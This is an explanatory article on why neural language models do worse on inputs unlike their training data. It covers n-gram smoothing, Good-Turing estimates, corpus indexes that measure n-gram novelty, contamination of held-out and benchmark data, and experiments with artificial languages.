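# Brittleness of neural language models on inputs unlike their training data

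## Why a language model meets word sequences it has never seen

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Engineers fit it to a large body of existing writing, called the training text. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks that learn most of their language ability this way. In use, a model has to score or continue sentences that nobody has written before. A brittle model performs worse when those sentences differ from the training text. Researchers treat the training text as a sample from an underlying pattern of frequencies, the training distribution, and call an input out-of-distribution when that pattern makes it very unlikely or impossible. Defining "worse" is difficult because unusual sentences are rare, and a good model should give them low probabilities.

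### Scoring a sentence by hand

The simplest language models, called n-gram models, count word sequences. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so a bigram has two and a trigram three. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from the n−1 words before it and ignores everything earlier. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example of a bigram model of 9,332 questions people asked a restaurant guide in Berkeley. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times in those questions, and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or 0.33. The model uses five such fractions to score the sentence "i want english food". The loss in the last column, also called surprisal, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability.

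| Step | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "i" opens the sentence | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| "want" after "i" | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| "english" after "want" | 0.0011 | 6.81 |
| "food" after "english" | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| the sentence ends after "food" | 0.68 | 0.39 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.000031. The losses add up to 10.39, an average of 2.08 per step. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Because perplexity is a per-word average, it can be used to compare texts of different lengths. Jurafsky and Martin trained three models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used only single-word frequencies, 170 for the bigram model and 109 for the trigram model.

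Two thirds of the loss in the restaurant sentence comes from the word "english", which has a probability of 0.0011 after "want". "Want" occurs 927 times in the questions, so this probability corresponds to a single occurrence of "want english". If that user had asked for something else, the count and the probability of the whole sentence would both have been zero.

Current models read tokens, which are words or parts of words. These parts can be as small as single letters, so a new text can never contain a token that is missing from the model's vocabulary. It can still combine tokens in new ways.

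### Why new sequences keep turning up

Shakespeare's works run to 884,647 words and use 29,066 different ones, which could form 844 million pairs. Even if no pair ever repeated, the works would cover about a tenth of one percent of them. This is a weaker argument than it appears, because most of the missing pairs are junk that no one would write. Better evidence comes from Rosenfeld (2000), in *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, who reports a count over sequences that writers did produce. After 38 million words of newspaper articles, a full third of the trigrams in new articles from the same source were still novel. Those are sequences of three words, in the same genre and from the same newsroom. Longer sequences fare worse, since the number of possible sequences multiplies with every added word. A larger corpus helps, but it also tempts the modeller to use longer contexts, and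 the gaps then return. (Indexes that search trillions of tokens of training text now make it possible to check whether a given sequence occurs.)

The chance that the next item drawn will be new can be estimated by dividing the number of items that occur exactly once in a sample by the sample's size. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised this estimate during the Second World War while working on the Enigma ciphers. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) restates Good's result in terms of the missing mass, which is the total true probability of all items absent from the sample and equals the chance that the next draw will be new.

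Suppose a text contains 1,000 word pairs: 250 different pairs occur once, 150 occur twice and 90 occur five times. The Good-Turing estimate is 250/1,000, so about one in four of the next pairs should be new. This is because if we remove any one of the 1,000 pairs and look for it among the other 999, it will be missing only if it occurred once. Each of those 250 pairs, a quarter of the sample, would have been new if it had come last.

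Applying the same formula in reverse to Rosenfeld's figure implies that nearly 13 million of the 38 million trigrams in his newspaper text appeared only once. That fits his remark that the vast majority of the distinct trigrams occurred only once.

The estimate assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, but running text breaks this assumption because neighbouring pairs overlap and topics change. According to *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018), the estimate's relative error shrinks with more data for some distributions but not all. It does shrink when probabilities fall off roughly as a power law, and word frequencies come close to that, so the estimate suits language better than data in general. However, it gives only the total probability of the unseen pairs, and dividing that quarter among them is a separate and harder problem.

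### Smoothing and backing off

A model that used raw counts would give zero probability to all word sequences missing from its training data. Jurafsky and Martin's example is a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but not "ruby slippers". Any sentence with the phrase then has probability zero, however ordinary its other words, because the model multiplies the probabilities of the words and one of them is zero. The perplexity of an entire test text containing the phrase is also undefined, since computing it would mean dividing by zero.

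Smoothing removes these zeros by taking some probability from the n-grams that occur and giving it to those that do not. The crudest version adds one to every count. In the restaurant questions, "chinese" occurs 158 times, 82 of them before "food", so "food" has a probability of 0.52 after "chinese". Adding one for each of the 1,446 words in the vocabulary lowers this to 83/1,604, or 0.052, a large distortion for one of the most common phrases in the corpus. Adding a small fraction instead of one does less damage, but it still treats every absent continuation alike, and Cho (2015), in *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, calls the result "quite horrible".

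Better methods also use shorter contexts. Interpolation takes a weighted average of the trigram, bigram and single-word estimates. The modeller must set the weights on text kept apart from the training text, because weights fitted to the training text would all go to the longest context. Back-off uses the shorter context only when the longer one has a count of zero. A popular rough version multiplies the shorter-context score by 0.4, and the results no longer sum to one. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the standard around 2000, subtracts a little from every count and then uses the number of different words a given word has followed, rather than how often it occurs. "Kong" may be frequent in the news, but it nearly always follows "Hong", so it gets little probability after any other word.

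Backing off discards useful information. In Cho's example, a corpus contains "chases a cat", "chases a dog" and "chases a rabbit" but not "chases a llama". The model falls back on the frequency of "a llama" and ignores the fact that the other three are animals. If "chases a percentage" were also absent, it would score higher than "chases a llama" in any corpus where "a percentage" is more common than "a llama". Backing off can also overestimate the probability of a sequence. If two common words never occur side by side because grammar forbids it, the model ignores the evidence their absence provides.

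### How a neural model fills the gap

A neural language model replaces the table of counts with vectors, lists of numbers that training adjusts. The network turns the preceding words into one context vector, and each word in the vocabulary has an output vector. To score a candidate word, the network multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. It then exponentiates every score and divides each result by their total to turn the scores into probabilities. A word becomes likely when its output vector points the same way as the context vector.

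Cho gives the example of a three-sentence training text that contains the pairs "three teams", "four teams" and "four groups", but not "three groups". Because "teams" follows both "three" and "four", training moves the context vectors of those two words closer together. Because "teams" and "groups" both follow "four", training also moves their output vectors closer together. The context vector for "three" then aligns with the output vector for "groups", so the model gives "three groups" a sensible probability.

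In an invented example with two-entry vectors, "four" is (3, 0) and "three" is (2.8, 0.5). The output vectors are (1, 0.2) for "teams", (1, 0) for "groups" and (0, 1) for "are". After "three", the dot-product scores for these words are 2.9, 2.8 and 0.5, which become probabilities of about 50, 45 and 5 percent. A table of raw bigram counts would give "groups" zero probability after "three" if that pair never appeared in the training data.

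Cho's claim that the network *must* place "three" near "four" is too strong. By his own equation, two contexts can give "teams" the same score even if their vectors are far apart, as long as the difference between those vectors is at right angles to the vector for "teams". A network with spare capacity could even reproduce the counts from the three sentences, giving "three groups" a probability of almost zero. In practice, the network probably places similar words near each other because its capacity is limited, with some hundreds of numbers per word for a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In real text, "three" and "four" also share far more than one neighbouring word.

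Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026) prove the reverse in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, showing that nearby context vectors must produce similar predictions. They measure the difference between predictions by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is the true one. For a network that scores words as described above, this divergence is at most twice the distance between the context vectors times the length of the longest output vector. They also tested the benefit of sharing on its own, in a bigram model of Wikipedia text, by mixing into each word's counts those of fifty words with similar vectors. Perplexity fell from about 700 to 520 when they started from crude additive smoothing, but only from about 310 to 295 when they started from Kneser-Ney. Similarity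 between words therefore carries information that counts lack, but it adds less when the counting method is already good.

A model can generalize to a word pair missing from its training text only if each word has appeared in contexts that tie it to other words. If "four teams" were removed from Cho's training text, "three" and "four" would no longer share a neighbour. Nothing in training would then make their vectors similar, and the model would have no basis for predicting "three groups". Large models build the context vector from the whole preceding text, but their last step is the same, so this condition also applies to longer combinations.

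### What it means to do worse

Raw loss, excess loss, contrastive accuracy and task accuracy can each get worse as inputs become less like the training text, though not necessarily together.

The table above lists raw losses, and a high loss on an unusual sentence is weak evidence that the model is poor. A horse race that Jurafsky and Martin borrow from an information theory textbook shows why. Eight horses run, and their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and, for the last four, 1/64 each. With base-2 logarithms, a forecaster who states these true chances has an average loss of 2 bits, and one who rates all eight horses equal has an average loss of 3 bits. But when one of the last four horses wins, the accurate forecaster's loss is 6 bits and the other's is still 3, so the better forecaster looks worse on that race alone. A rare sentence is like a win by one of those four horses,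 so even an accurate model can have a high loss on it.

Excess loss corrects for this. It is the part of the loss that a predictor with the true probabilities would have avoided, which for the ignorant forecaster is 1 bit per race. It cannot be negative on average, but it can be on a single outcome, as with the outsider. Nobody knows the true probabilities of English, but Balasundaram and colleagues show that the loss on a fixed test text splits exactly into a floor, set by the text's own next-word frequencies, and a remainder that depends on the model. On their Wikipedia text, the floor corresponds to a perplexity of 33.5 and the Kneser-Ney model reached about 310, so the losses are 3.5 and 5.7 nats and the excess is at most 2.2 nats. The true excess may be smaller because the floor is too low, since a context that occurs only once in the test text looks perfectly predictable there.

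Comparing two models on the same text avoids the problem, since the unavoidable part of the loss is the same for both and any gap in loss is a gap in excess loss. Rosenfeld, who listed "brittleness across domains" among the weaknesses of language models, gives an example of each kind of comparison. A model trained on Dow Jones newswire doubled its perplexity on Associated Press newswire from the same period, but some of the increase could come from the second newswire being harder to predict. His stronger example compares two sets of training data on the same target. For modelling casual telephone conversations, 2 million words of conversation transcripts worked much better than 140 million words of broadcast news.

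Contrastive accuracy is the share of minimal pairs in which a model gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. A minimal pair is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is acceptable. The measure compares probabilities within a pair because probability on its own is a poor guide to grammar. Cho contrasts Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but absurd, with "Jane and me went to see a movie yesterday", which breaks a rule of formal English but sounds normal. A model may well give the second sentence a higher probability, and this would not be a fault. A fair test compares Chomsky's sentence with the same sentence using "sleeps" instead of "sleep". The model can rank these two versions correctly even if it finds both extremely improbable, so their rarity does not excuse a wrong ranking.

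Task accuracy is the share of correct results when a model is used for a task, such as answering questions or transcribing speech. It correlates only loosely with loss. Rosenfeld's rule of thumb for speech recognisers in 2000 was that a 5 percent cut in perplexity usually made no practical difference, while a cut of 10 to 20 percent usually, but not always, brought some improvement. The weak correlation matters most when the right answer does not depend on how common the wording is. An arithmetic problem has the same answer in odd English as in plain English, and a model that solves only the plain version is brittle, whatever its loss on either.

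## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

Whether a model performs worse on inputs less like its training text depends on how researchers measure similarity. The most direct measures require searching the training text for the input, so researchers can use them only when the developer has published that text. For other models, they use word counts from outside sources or the model's own perplexity on the input.

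### Looking up word sequences

N-gram novelty is the share of an input's n-grams that never occur in the training text. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, call it n-novelty and add a second measure, the non-novel suffix length. This is the length, at a given position in the input, of the longest stretch that ends there and also occurs somewhere in the training text. (One sentence of the paper defines n-novelty as the share that did occur, but its example and results use the share that did not.)

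In their example, each token is a single character. The corpus is "hello$world$", where each dollar sign marks the end of a document, and the input is "lloyd".

| Input read so far | Longest ending that occurs in the corpus | Suffix length |
|---|---|---|
| l | l | 1 |
| ll | ll | 2 |
| llo | llo | 3 |
| lloy | none | 0 |
| lloyd | d | 1 |

The mean suffix length is 1.4 and the maximum is 3. Of the five single characters, only "y" is new, so the novelty for n = 1 is 1/5. Of the four pairs, "oy" and "yd" are new, so the novelty for n = 2 is 2/4. Of the three triples, only "llo" occurs in the corpus, so the novelty for n = 3 is 2/3. Both four-character sequences are new, so the novelty for n = 4 is 2/2. The suffix lengths alone determine these fractions, because an n-gram is new exactly when the suffix length at its last character is less than n. For example, the four pairs end at positions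 with lengths 2, 3, 0 and 1, and two of those are below 2.

In real text, the share of n-grams missing from the training data depends almost entirely on n. Merrill and colleagues compared 500 documents with the Pile, a public training corpus of 334 billion tokens of web text, books, code and email. The documents were Reddit posts and scientific papers written after data collection for the Pile ended. Five percent of their two-token sequences were missing from the Pile, compared with 98 percent of their ten-token sequences. Novelty at n = 10 is therefore near its maximum for almost any new text and can hardly distinguish an ordinary sentence from a strange one. Suffix length, which requires no choice of n, averaged 4.7 tokens in the same documents, and the longest match was 66 tokens.

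In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence that this length is informative. For each token in a sample of held-out text, they found the longest stretch just before it that also occurs in the Pile, then checked which tokens follow that stretch there. The actual token made up more than half of these continuations in 47 percent of cases, and in over 75 percent of cases where the match was at least 15 tokens long.

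All these lookups require an exact match. Replacing one word in the middle of a long sentence, even with a synonym, can make n of its n-grams new and reduce the suffix length to almost nothing. A paraphrase can therefore appear as far from the training data as gibberish. The lookups also don't capture grammatical structure, so researchers measure that with compound divergence, which compares how often combinations of parts occur in the training and test sets.

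Novelty also doesn't measure frequency. Both "is" and "are" occur in the Pile, so neither is novel, but "is" occurs about 140 million times and "are" about 29 million. Counts preserve such differences. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) score a text by counting how often each of its six-token sequences occurs in the training corpus, averaging the counts and taking the logarithm. Because they average before taking the logarithm, one stock phrase can dominate the score. A sentence with ten such sequences, nine that never occur and one that occurs a million times, gets the same score as a sentence whose ten sequences occur 100,000 times each.

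### Searching the whole corpus

Reading through the Pile for every query would be too slow, and a table of all its n-grams would be too big. Liu and colleagues estimate that for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of just the five-token sequences would take up 28 terabytes.

They use a suffix array instead. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the corpus, so there are as many suffixes as tokens. The array lists the starting positions of the suffixes, sorted alphabetically by suffix. In "hello$world$", the suffixes that begin with "l" are "ld$", "llo$world$" and "lo$world$", which are next to one another in the array. To count "l", a program finds the first and last entries of that block and calculates the number of entries from their positions. It finds each one by binary search, which halves the remaining list at every step, so searching a trillion entries takes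 about 40 steps.

The index needs 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for the pointer. It stays on disk, and counting how often a query occurs in the 1.4-trillion-token corpus takes about 20 milliseconds, whether the query is two tokens long or a thousand. To find the longest matching suffix, the program tries longer and longer endings of the query until one is missing from the corpus, then narrows down the length at which matches stop. This works because whenever a sequence occurs in the corpus, all its parts do too.

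Merrill and colleagues indexed the Pile with a word graph, a network of states joined by arrows labeled with tokens. Every sequence in the corpus matches a path from the start state. The program follows these arrows as it reads the input. For "lloyd", it follows "l", "l" and "o" but finds no arrow for "y". It then tries the shorter endings "lo" and "o", finds no "y" after either, and resets the length to zero. One pass gives the length of the longest matching suffix at every position, and the time it takes does not depend on the size of the corpus. However, the graph uses a lot of memory, at 29 bytes per token. Merrill and colleagues split the Pile into 30 parts and built a 327-gigabyte graph for each.

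Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, gave up speed to save space. They used an FM-index, a structure common in genetics, to index 46 terabytes of text. Their index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, plus a rearranged and compressed copy of the text from which a program can recompute the other entries.

| Index | Size for the Pile | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix array | about 2.3 terabytes | about 14 milliseconds per count |
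| Word graph | about 9.8 terabytes | 1 to 10 milliseconds per token |
| FM-index | about 0.6 terabytes | up to 0.4 seconds to count a string of ten characters |

The word graph takes up 29 bytes per token, which Xu and colleagues list as 29 times the size of the text. The Pile takes up about 1.25 terabytes, so the graph is closer to eight times the size of the text.

The word graph's speed advantage is also smaller when a suffix array handles consecutive tokens, because each search can reuse the last one. Liu and colleagues report 12 milliseconds per token for this method on the Pile. The comparison is rough because the machines differed, but it suggests that the word graph is anywhere from slightly faster to twelve times as fast, while using four times the memory. The FM-index suits occasional queries over very large collections. It takes 8 to 25 seconds to count the occurrences of a 1,000-character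 string in corpora of 9 to 17 terabytes, which is too slow for measuring suffix lengths token by token.

### Held-out text that is not new

Researchers usually test a model on held-out text, which they set aside before training. Merrill and colleagues checked 500 such documents from the Pile's validation set, each cut to 1,000 tokens. Of these, 25.0 percent shared a 50-token sequence with the training set, 13.6 percent shared a 100-token sequence, and 2.4 percent shared the entire 1,000-token sequence.

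Long sequences of ordinary text should almost never match the training data by chance. Merrill and colleagues assume that 90 percent of tokens carry at least 1.8 bits of surprisal, so each of these tokens has a probability of at most 0.29 given the preceding text. A 50-token sequence then contains 45 such tokens, and the probability that it matches one particular sequence is at most 0.29 to the 45th power, or roughly 4 × 10⁻²⁵. The Pile contains about 334 billion sequences of this length, so the probability of matching any of them is at most about 10⁻¹³. A 1,000-token document contains 951 such sequences, and the probability that at least one matches is still below one in a billion. By the same reasoning, nearly all sequences of 23 or more tokens should be new.

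The assumption fails for boilerplate. The second line of a software licence is easy to predict, and one 64-token stretch of the Apache licence occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Some of the 25 percent may therefore be standard wording that any new document of the same kind would also contain. That explanation is much less plausible for the documents that match in full. The mean suffix length was 29.9 tokens in the validation set and 4.7 in the documents written after the Pile, but those later documents were Reddit posts and scientific papers, which probably contain less boilerplate than the Pile does.

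Liu and colleagues removed a document from the Pile's training data if at least 80 percent of its 13-token sequences also occurred in the evaluation data. This removed 1.3 million documents, or 0.6 percent, nearly three quarters of them from the code-sharing site GitHub. In their sample of validation text, the longest match with the training data then averaged about 8 tokens. Without such filtering, a low perplexity on held-out text may reflect copying as well as prediction.

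Test questions leak into training data too. Xu and colleagues cut benchmark questions into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its strings occurred in a corpus. In DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte training corpus of web text, 27.7 percent of the questions they sampled from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, were dirty. Across all the benchmarks, 82.6 percent of the dirty entries in that corpus appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the dirty rate was 0.2 percent in DCLM-baseline, 5.5 percent in one web crawl from early 2025 and 0.8 percent in the next, so contamination varies a good deal between crawls. These rates miss reworded copies because the search is exact and case-sensitive.

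### Word frequency

A list of word frequencies is enough to measure how rare an input's words are, even when the training text is secret. The usual measure is the Zipf scale, the base-10 logarithm of a word's occurrences per billion words. A word that occurs once per million words scores 3, and each additional point represents a tenfold increase in frequency. The University of Nottingham, which hosts a database of British word frequencies, counts values from 1 to 3 as low and from 4 to 7 as high.

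White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, use the scale to build test sentences from words in three bands: 3.5 to 5.5, 2.4 to 3.2, and 1.2 to 2.2. The median word in the top band is about 160 times as common as the median word in the bottom band. Their values come from wordfreq, a free collection of word counts with data up to 2021. Its creator, Robyn Speer, explains in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that machine-generated text has since skewed word frequencies. According to PyPI, the site that distributes the software, wordfreq's largest lists cover only words that occur at least once per 100 million words, a Zipf value of 1. Invented words and very rare real ones can both fall below that.

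A word-frequency list from an outside source may not match a particular model's training data. White and Arase's results suggest that this matters little on average. They grouped grammatical sentences into bins by word frequency and computed the average log probability per word in each bin for seven models. It fell steadily as the words became rarer, with rank correlations between 0.979 and 0.993, even though the frequencies didn't come from any of the models' training data. However, the measure covers only single words, so it doesn't change when the words of a sentence are scrambled.

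### Perplexity as a stand-in

When a model's training data is not public, researchers often use the model's perplexity on an input to measure how far the input lies from that data, because a model should assign low probability to text that is rare in its training data. Haller and colleagues used this measure to study how well a model's internal activations separate true statements from false ones. They altered sets of statements with typos, stray punctuation, inverted word order, negation or translation, and took the average perplexity of each altered set as its distance from the training data.

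They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public and searchable through Infini-gram. Across twelve versions of one set of statements, average perplexity had a correlation of −0.69 with the six-token counts in Dolma. The correlation is in the expected direction, but "highly correlated" overstates the evidence. With twelve points, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to −0.9. Even this interval assumes that the points are independent, although several of the alterations apply the same noise at different strengths. Each point is also an average over many statements, so the result does not establish that perplexity ranks individual sentences correctly.

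Haller and colleagues also ran a more useful check, repeating the main analysis with counts in place of perplexity. True and false statements still became harder to separate as distance grew. Haller and colleagues say the decline was steeper with counts, but their slopes show this for only one of the two methods they compared. That method's slope grew in size from 0.46 to 0.91, while the other's shrank from 0.64 to 0.36. The two perplexity slopes are also identical to those they report for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, so the comparison may mix models.

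Perplexity responds to more than distance. A list of telephone numbers is hard to predict however many such lists a model has read, just as an outsider's win costs even an accurate forecaster a high loss. A model can also find a token improbable when the training data points straight to it. Among the tokens to which Llama-2 models gave very low probabilities, Liu and colleagues found that the longest match in the Pile still favoured the correct one more than 20 percent of the time. (Llama-2's own training data is secret, so the Pile is only an approximate reference.)

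Translation causes the opposite problem. Translating the statements into French or Spanish changed almost every word sequence in them, yet it did not measurably raise perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B. The model was presumably trained on plenty of text in both languages, in which case the low perplexity correctly indicates that the language is familiar. But a given fact may have appeared in the training data only in English, and perplexity does not measure whether it also appeared in French or Spanish.

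Using perplexity to measure distance from the training data can also be circular, because the perplexity comes from the model under test. It is circular if the outcome is loss, since average loss and perplexity rise together by definition. Accuracy on a task could in principle stay level while perplexity rises, so a decline in accuracy is a real finding. Its cause remains uncertain, though, because a model that has learned a subject badly may have both high perplexity and low accuracy on it, regardless of how much of the subject its training text contained.

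The Dolma counts and Zipf frequencies come from outside the model, so they avoid this circularity. The decline that Haller and colleagues found with the Dolma counts therefore cannot be a by-product of using the model's own probabilities. The Zipf frequencies closely match seven models' probabilities, which supports using perplexity to measure word rarity, but not to measure unfamiliar word order or structure.

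Comparisons between models are still risky because each model's perplexity has its own scale. Suppose the same typos lower two models' accuracy by 10 points each, while perplexity rises from 20 to 60 for the smaller model and from 10 to 20 for the larger. Per unit of added perplexity, the larger model looks four times as brittle, although both lost the same amount of accuracy on the same sentences.

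## Probability estimates for unseen and rare word sequences

An index of the training text lets researchers sort the tokens of a new document by whether they complete a sequence that occurs in that text, then compare the model's loss on the two groups. Merrill and colleagues did this for Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, using 5,000 validation documents of 1,000 tokens each. For every length n, they put a token in the seen group if the n-gram ending at that token occurs in the Pile, and in the unseen group if only its first n−1 tokens occur there as a sequence. If the Pile contained "chases a cat" but not "chases a llama", then for n = 3 "cat" would be in the seen group and "llama" in the unseen group.

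The average loss was lower in the seen group at every length, and roughly 50 percent lower above n = 10. Halving the loss on a token means taking the square root of its probability, so a probability of 1 in 100 would rise to 1 in 10. Beyond n = 80, the results for the unseen group become noisy because few tokens qualify.

Merrill and colleagues' formula for this quantity averages the probabilities, but they mean the loss. They describe the quantity as surprisal and plot it on a scale that runs up to 7, whereas an average of probabilities cannot exceed 1.

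Among sequences that occur in the Pile, Merrill and colleagues found that loss fell as frequency rose, at every length they plotted from 4 to 128 tokens. They warn that this pattern could distort multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of answer labels. The label "a)" occurs about 25 million times in the Pile and "d)" about 11 million times. If a model's probabilities for the labels followed those counts, its loss would be 0.8 higher on "d)" than on "a)" for every question, even though a label's frequency has no bearing on which answer is right.

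### A perfect predictor would also show a gap

The difference in loss between the seen and unseen groups is much weaker evidence of brittleness than it looks. When a long run of words appears in the training text but never with a particular continuation, that continuation is usually surprising, and a predictor with the true probabilities would also have a high loss on it.

Suppose a ten-token sequence occurs 100 times in the training text. One continuation has a true probability of 0.9, and ten others have 0.01 each. The common continuation is practically certain to occur at least once, but each rare one has a 37 percent chance of never occurring. The unseen group therefore consists entirely of rare continuations, on which a perfect predictor has a loss of 4.6. Its average loss in the seen group is 0.4, which is over 90 percent lower, even though its probabilities are exactly correct for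 both groups.

The effect of frequency has the same weakness. A sequence may be frequent partly because its last token nearly always follows the others, and then that token really is easy to predict.

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that seen sequences may be easier to complete for other reasons, but they do not consider this a significant issue and support that view with a check on position. Tokens late in a document are usually easier to predict because more text precedes them, so the result would be misleading if the longer matches clustered there. They found that the share of novel n-grams stayed roughly constant throughout the documents. This makes position an unlikely explanation, but it does not address how predictable the tokens are.

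Many of the Pile's validation documents also share long passages with its training set, so the low loss on long seen sequences may partly reflect memorization. The 50 percent gap therefore combines memorization, real differences in predictability and any error the model makes on unseen sequences, and separating them requires knowing the true probabilities.

### An artificial language with known probabilities

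In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) replaced English with an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They trained a medium-sized network with the GPT-2 architecture on 1.5 million sentences of web text, then treated that network as the language. They could generate as many sentences as they needed by sampling from it one token at a time, and calculate the exact probability of any sentence by multiplying the probabilities the network assigned to its tokens.

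They trained new networks on a million of these sentences and tested them on 500,000 others from the same source. For each test sentence x, they calculated

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x),

where p_M is the new network's probability and p_L is the true one. A negative error means that the new network underestimates the sentence.

The sentence "to me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis" has a true log probability of −41.48 in this language, which is a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁸. Even a sample of 30 million sentences would almost certainly not contain it. Suppose a new network gives it a log probability of −44.48. The error is −3.00, so the network's estimate is e⁻³, or about a twentieth, of the true probability. The network's loss on the sentence is 44.48. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 41.48, so the network's excess loss is 3.00.

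LeBrun and colleagues found that the networks consistently underestimated the probability of sentences from the language. Any imperfect model must do this on average, because its mean error in log probability over sentences sampled from the language is minus its excess loss. The size and pattern of the errors are therefore more informative than their direction.

The underestimation was worse for rarer sentences, and the networks did not compensate by overestimating the most common ones. Rare sentences tend to be long, so small errors on individual tokens could add up. To test this, LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by sentence length. The errors on longer sentences were larger than this product, so accumulation explains only part of the pattern.

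LeBrun and colleagues plot the errors without tabulating them, but their perplexities imply a minimum for the average. On held-out sentences from the language, a medium GPT-2 network had a perplexity of 25.4 after training on a million sentences, and one trained on 30 million had 21.6. The unavoidable loss is the same for both, so the first network's excess loss is at least the logarithm of 25.4/21.6, or 0.16 per token. Over a sentence of 20 tokens this adds up to 3.3, which means that the network typically gave such a sentence no more than about a twenty-sixth of its true probability. (The calculation is rough because the perplexities are averages over sentences.)

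### Seen and unseen sentences from the same source

The same experiment compares seen and unseen text more fairly than the one with Pythia, because its training and test sentences are samples from the same language and so are equally predictable on average. After about five passes through the training sentences, a medium network's average error on them was close to zero for both common and rare sentences. Its error on test sentences never reached zero, and it still underestimated the probability of the rarest ones the most. Training on a sentence therefore raises its estimated probability relative to equally predictable sentences that were not in the training data. The effect is probably smaller in large models, which are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times.

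*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to a toy grammar with six categories of ten words each. The grammar allows 100,000 five-word cores, some of which are missing from the training data. The study's hypothesis is that models generalize from the start of training, so grammatical strings missing from the training data need not start out less probable than observed ones. If so, the gap that LeBrun and colleagues found would come from memorization later in training.

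LeBrun and colleagues trained further networks on 60 successive batches of 500,000 new sentences, 30 million in all. The average error on test sentences shrank at first and then levelled off, and the networks still underestimated the probability of rare sentences. Starting from OpenAI's trained GPT-2 instead of a new network reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it.

A lack of capacity cannot explain this plateau. The network that defines the language is itself a medium GPT-2, so another medium GPT-2 with the right parameters would reproduce the language exactly. Using the large version lowered perplexity only from 21.6 to 21.3. The design of the network mattered more. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, had a perplexity of 36.5 when trained on a million sentences and still 35.0 when trained on 30 million.

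The remaining explanations are the training procedure and the amount of data. Thirty million sentences of at most 128 tokens contain fewer than 4 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the Pile. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about models trained on trillions of tokens.

### Where the missing probability goes

A model's probabilities add up to one, so if it underestimates some sentences, it must overestimate other strings. LeBrun and colleagues looked for overestimated strings among damaged sentences. They applied up to 30 random edits to each test sentence. Each edit swapped two tokens or deleted, inserted or replaced one. They then scored the resulting 15 million strings with the medium network trained on 30 million sentences.

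That network underestimated the probability of rare sentences taken directly from the language. As the number of edits to sentences grew, its estimates first came close to the true probabilities and then became too high, even when the edited strings had the same true probability as the unedited sentences. The network also overestimated the probability of most strings of randomly chosen tokens.

A model can overestimate the probability of ungrammatical strings and still rank them below grammatical ones. Suppose a sentence has a true log probability of −40 and a damaged version of it has −70. A model that assigns them −43 and −62 underestimates the first and overestimates the second, but it still ranks them correctly, with the margin reduced from 30 to 19. Errors of this size would reverse the ranking only if the true margin were below 11, so contrastive accuracy can stay high even when the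 probabilities are very inaccurate.

LeBrun and colleagues also did not measure how much of the missing probability goes to strings like the damaged sentences in their test. If a string has a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a model can overestimate it by a factor of 10²⁰ and still assign it only 10⁻⁸⁰. The total could still be large, because the number of possible strings is enormous.

LeBrun and colleagues found that networks' errors in estimating sentence probabilities depend on how predictable the language is. They made four versions of the language by changing the temperature, a number that divides the generating network's scores before it turns them into probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. Networks trained on these versions had perplexities ranging from 11.6 on the most predictable to 290.7 on the least,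 yet their errors were smaller on the less predictable versions at nearly every level of true sentence probability. The researchers conclude that the networks spread probability too evenly, which causes smaller errors when probability in the language is itself more evenly spread. Perplexity would have been a misleading measure of brittleness in this experiment, because higher perplexity went with better estimates.

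The artificial language differs from English in ways that could affect these results. One sentence sampled from it describes a woman and "her husband, elizabeth bailey". LeBrun and colleagues think English probably has more structure, and expect it to be harder to learn than a language generated by a network of the same design as the learners. That is plausible, but they cannot test it because the true probabilities of English are unknown.

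### New sequences in generated text

Generated text allows a rougher check that needs no artificial language. If a model had the true probabilities, text sampled from it would contain new sequences as often as fresh human text of the same kind. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?*, made this comparison for three networks trained on 103 million words of Wikipedia and for GPT-2, trained on 7.7 billion words from web pages. They gave each model 1,000 openings from held-out text and compared its continuations with the human ones. They counted a sequence as new if it appeared neither in the training text nor earlier in the same passage.

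Only 2 to 3 percent of the word pairs the Wikipedia models generated were new, compared with 6 percent in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17 to 22 percent for the models and 31 percent for the human text. But for sequences longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text.

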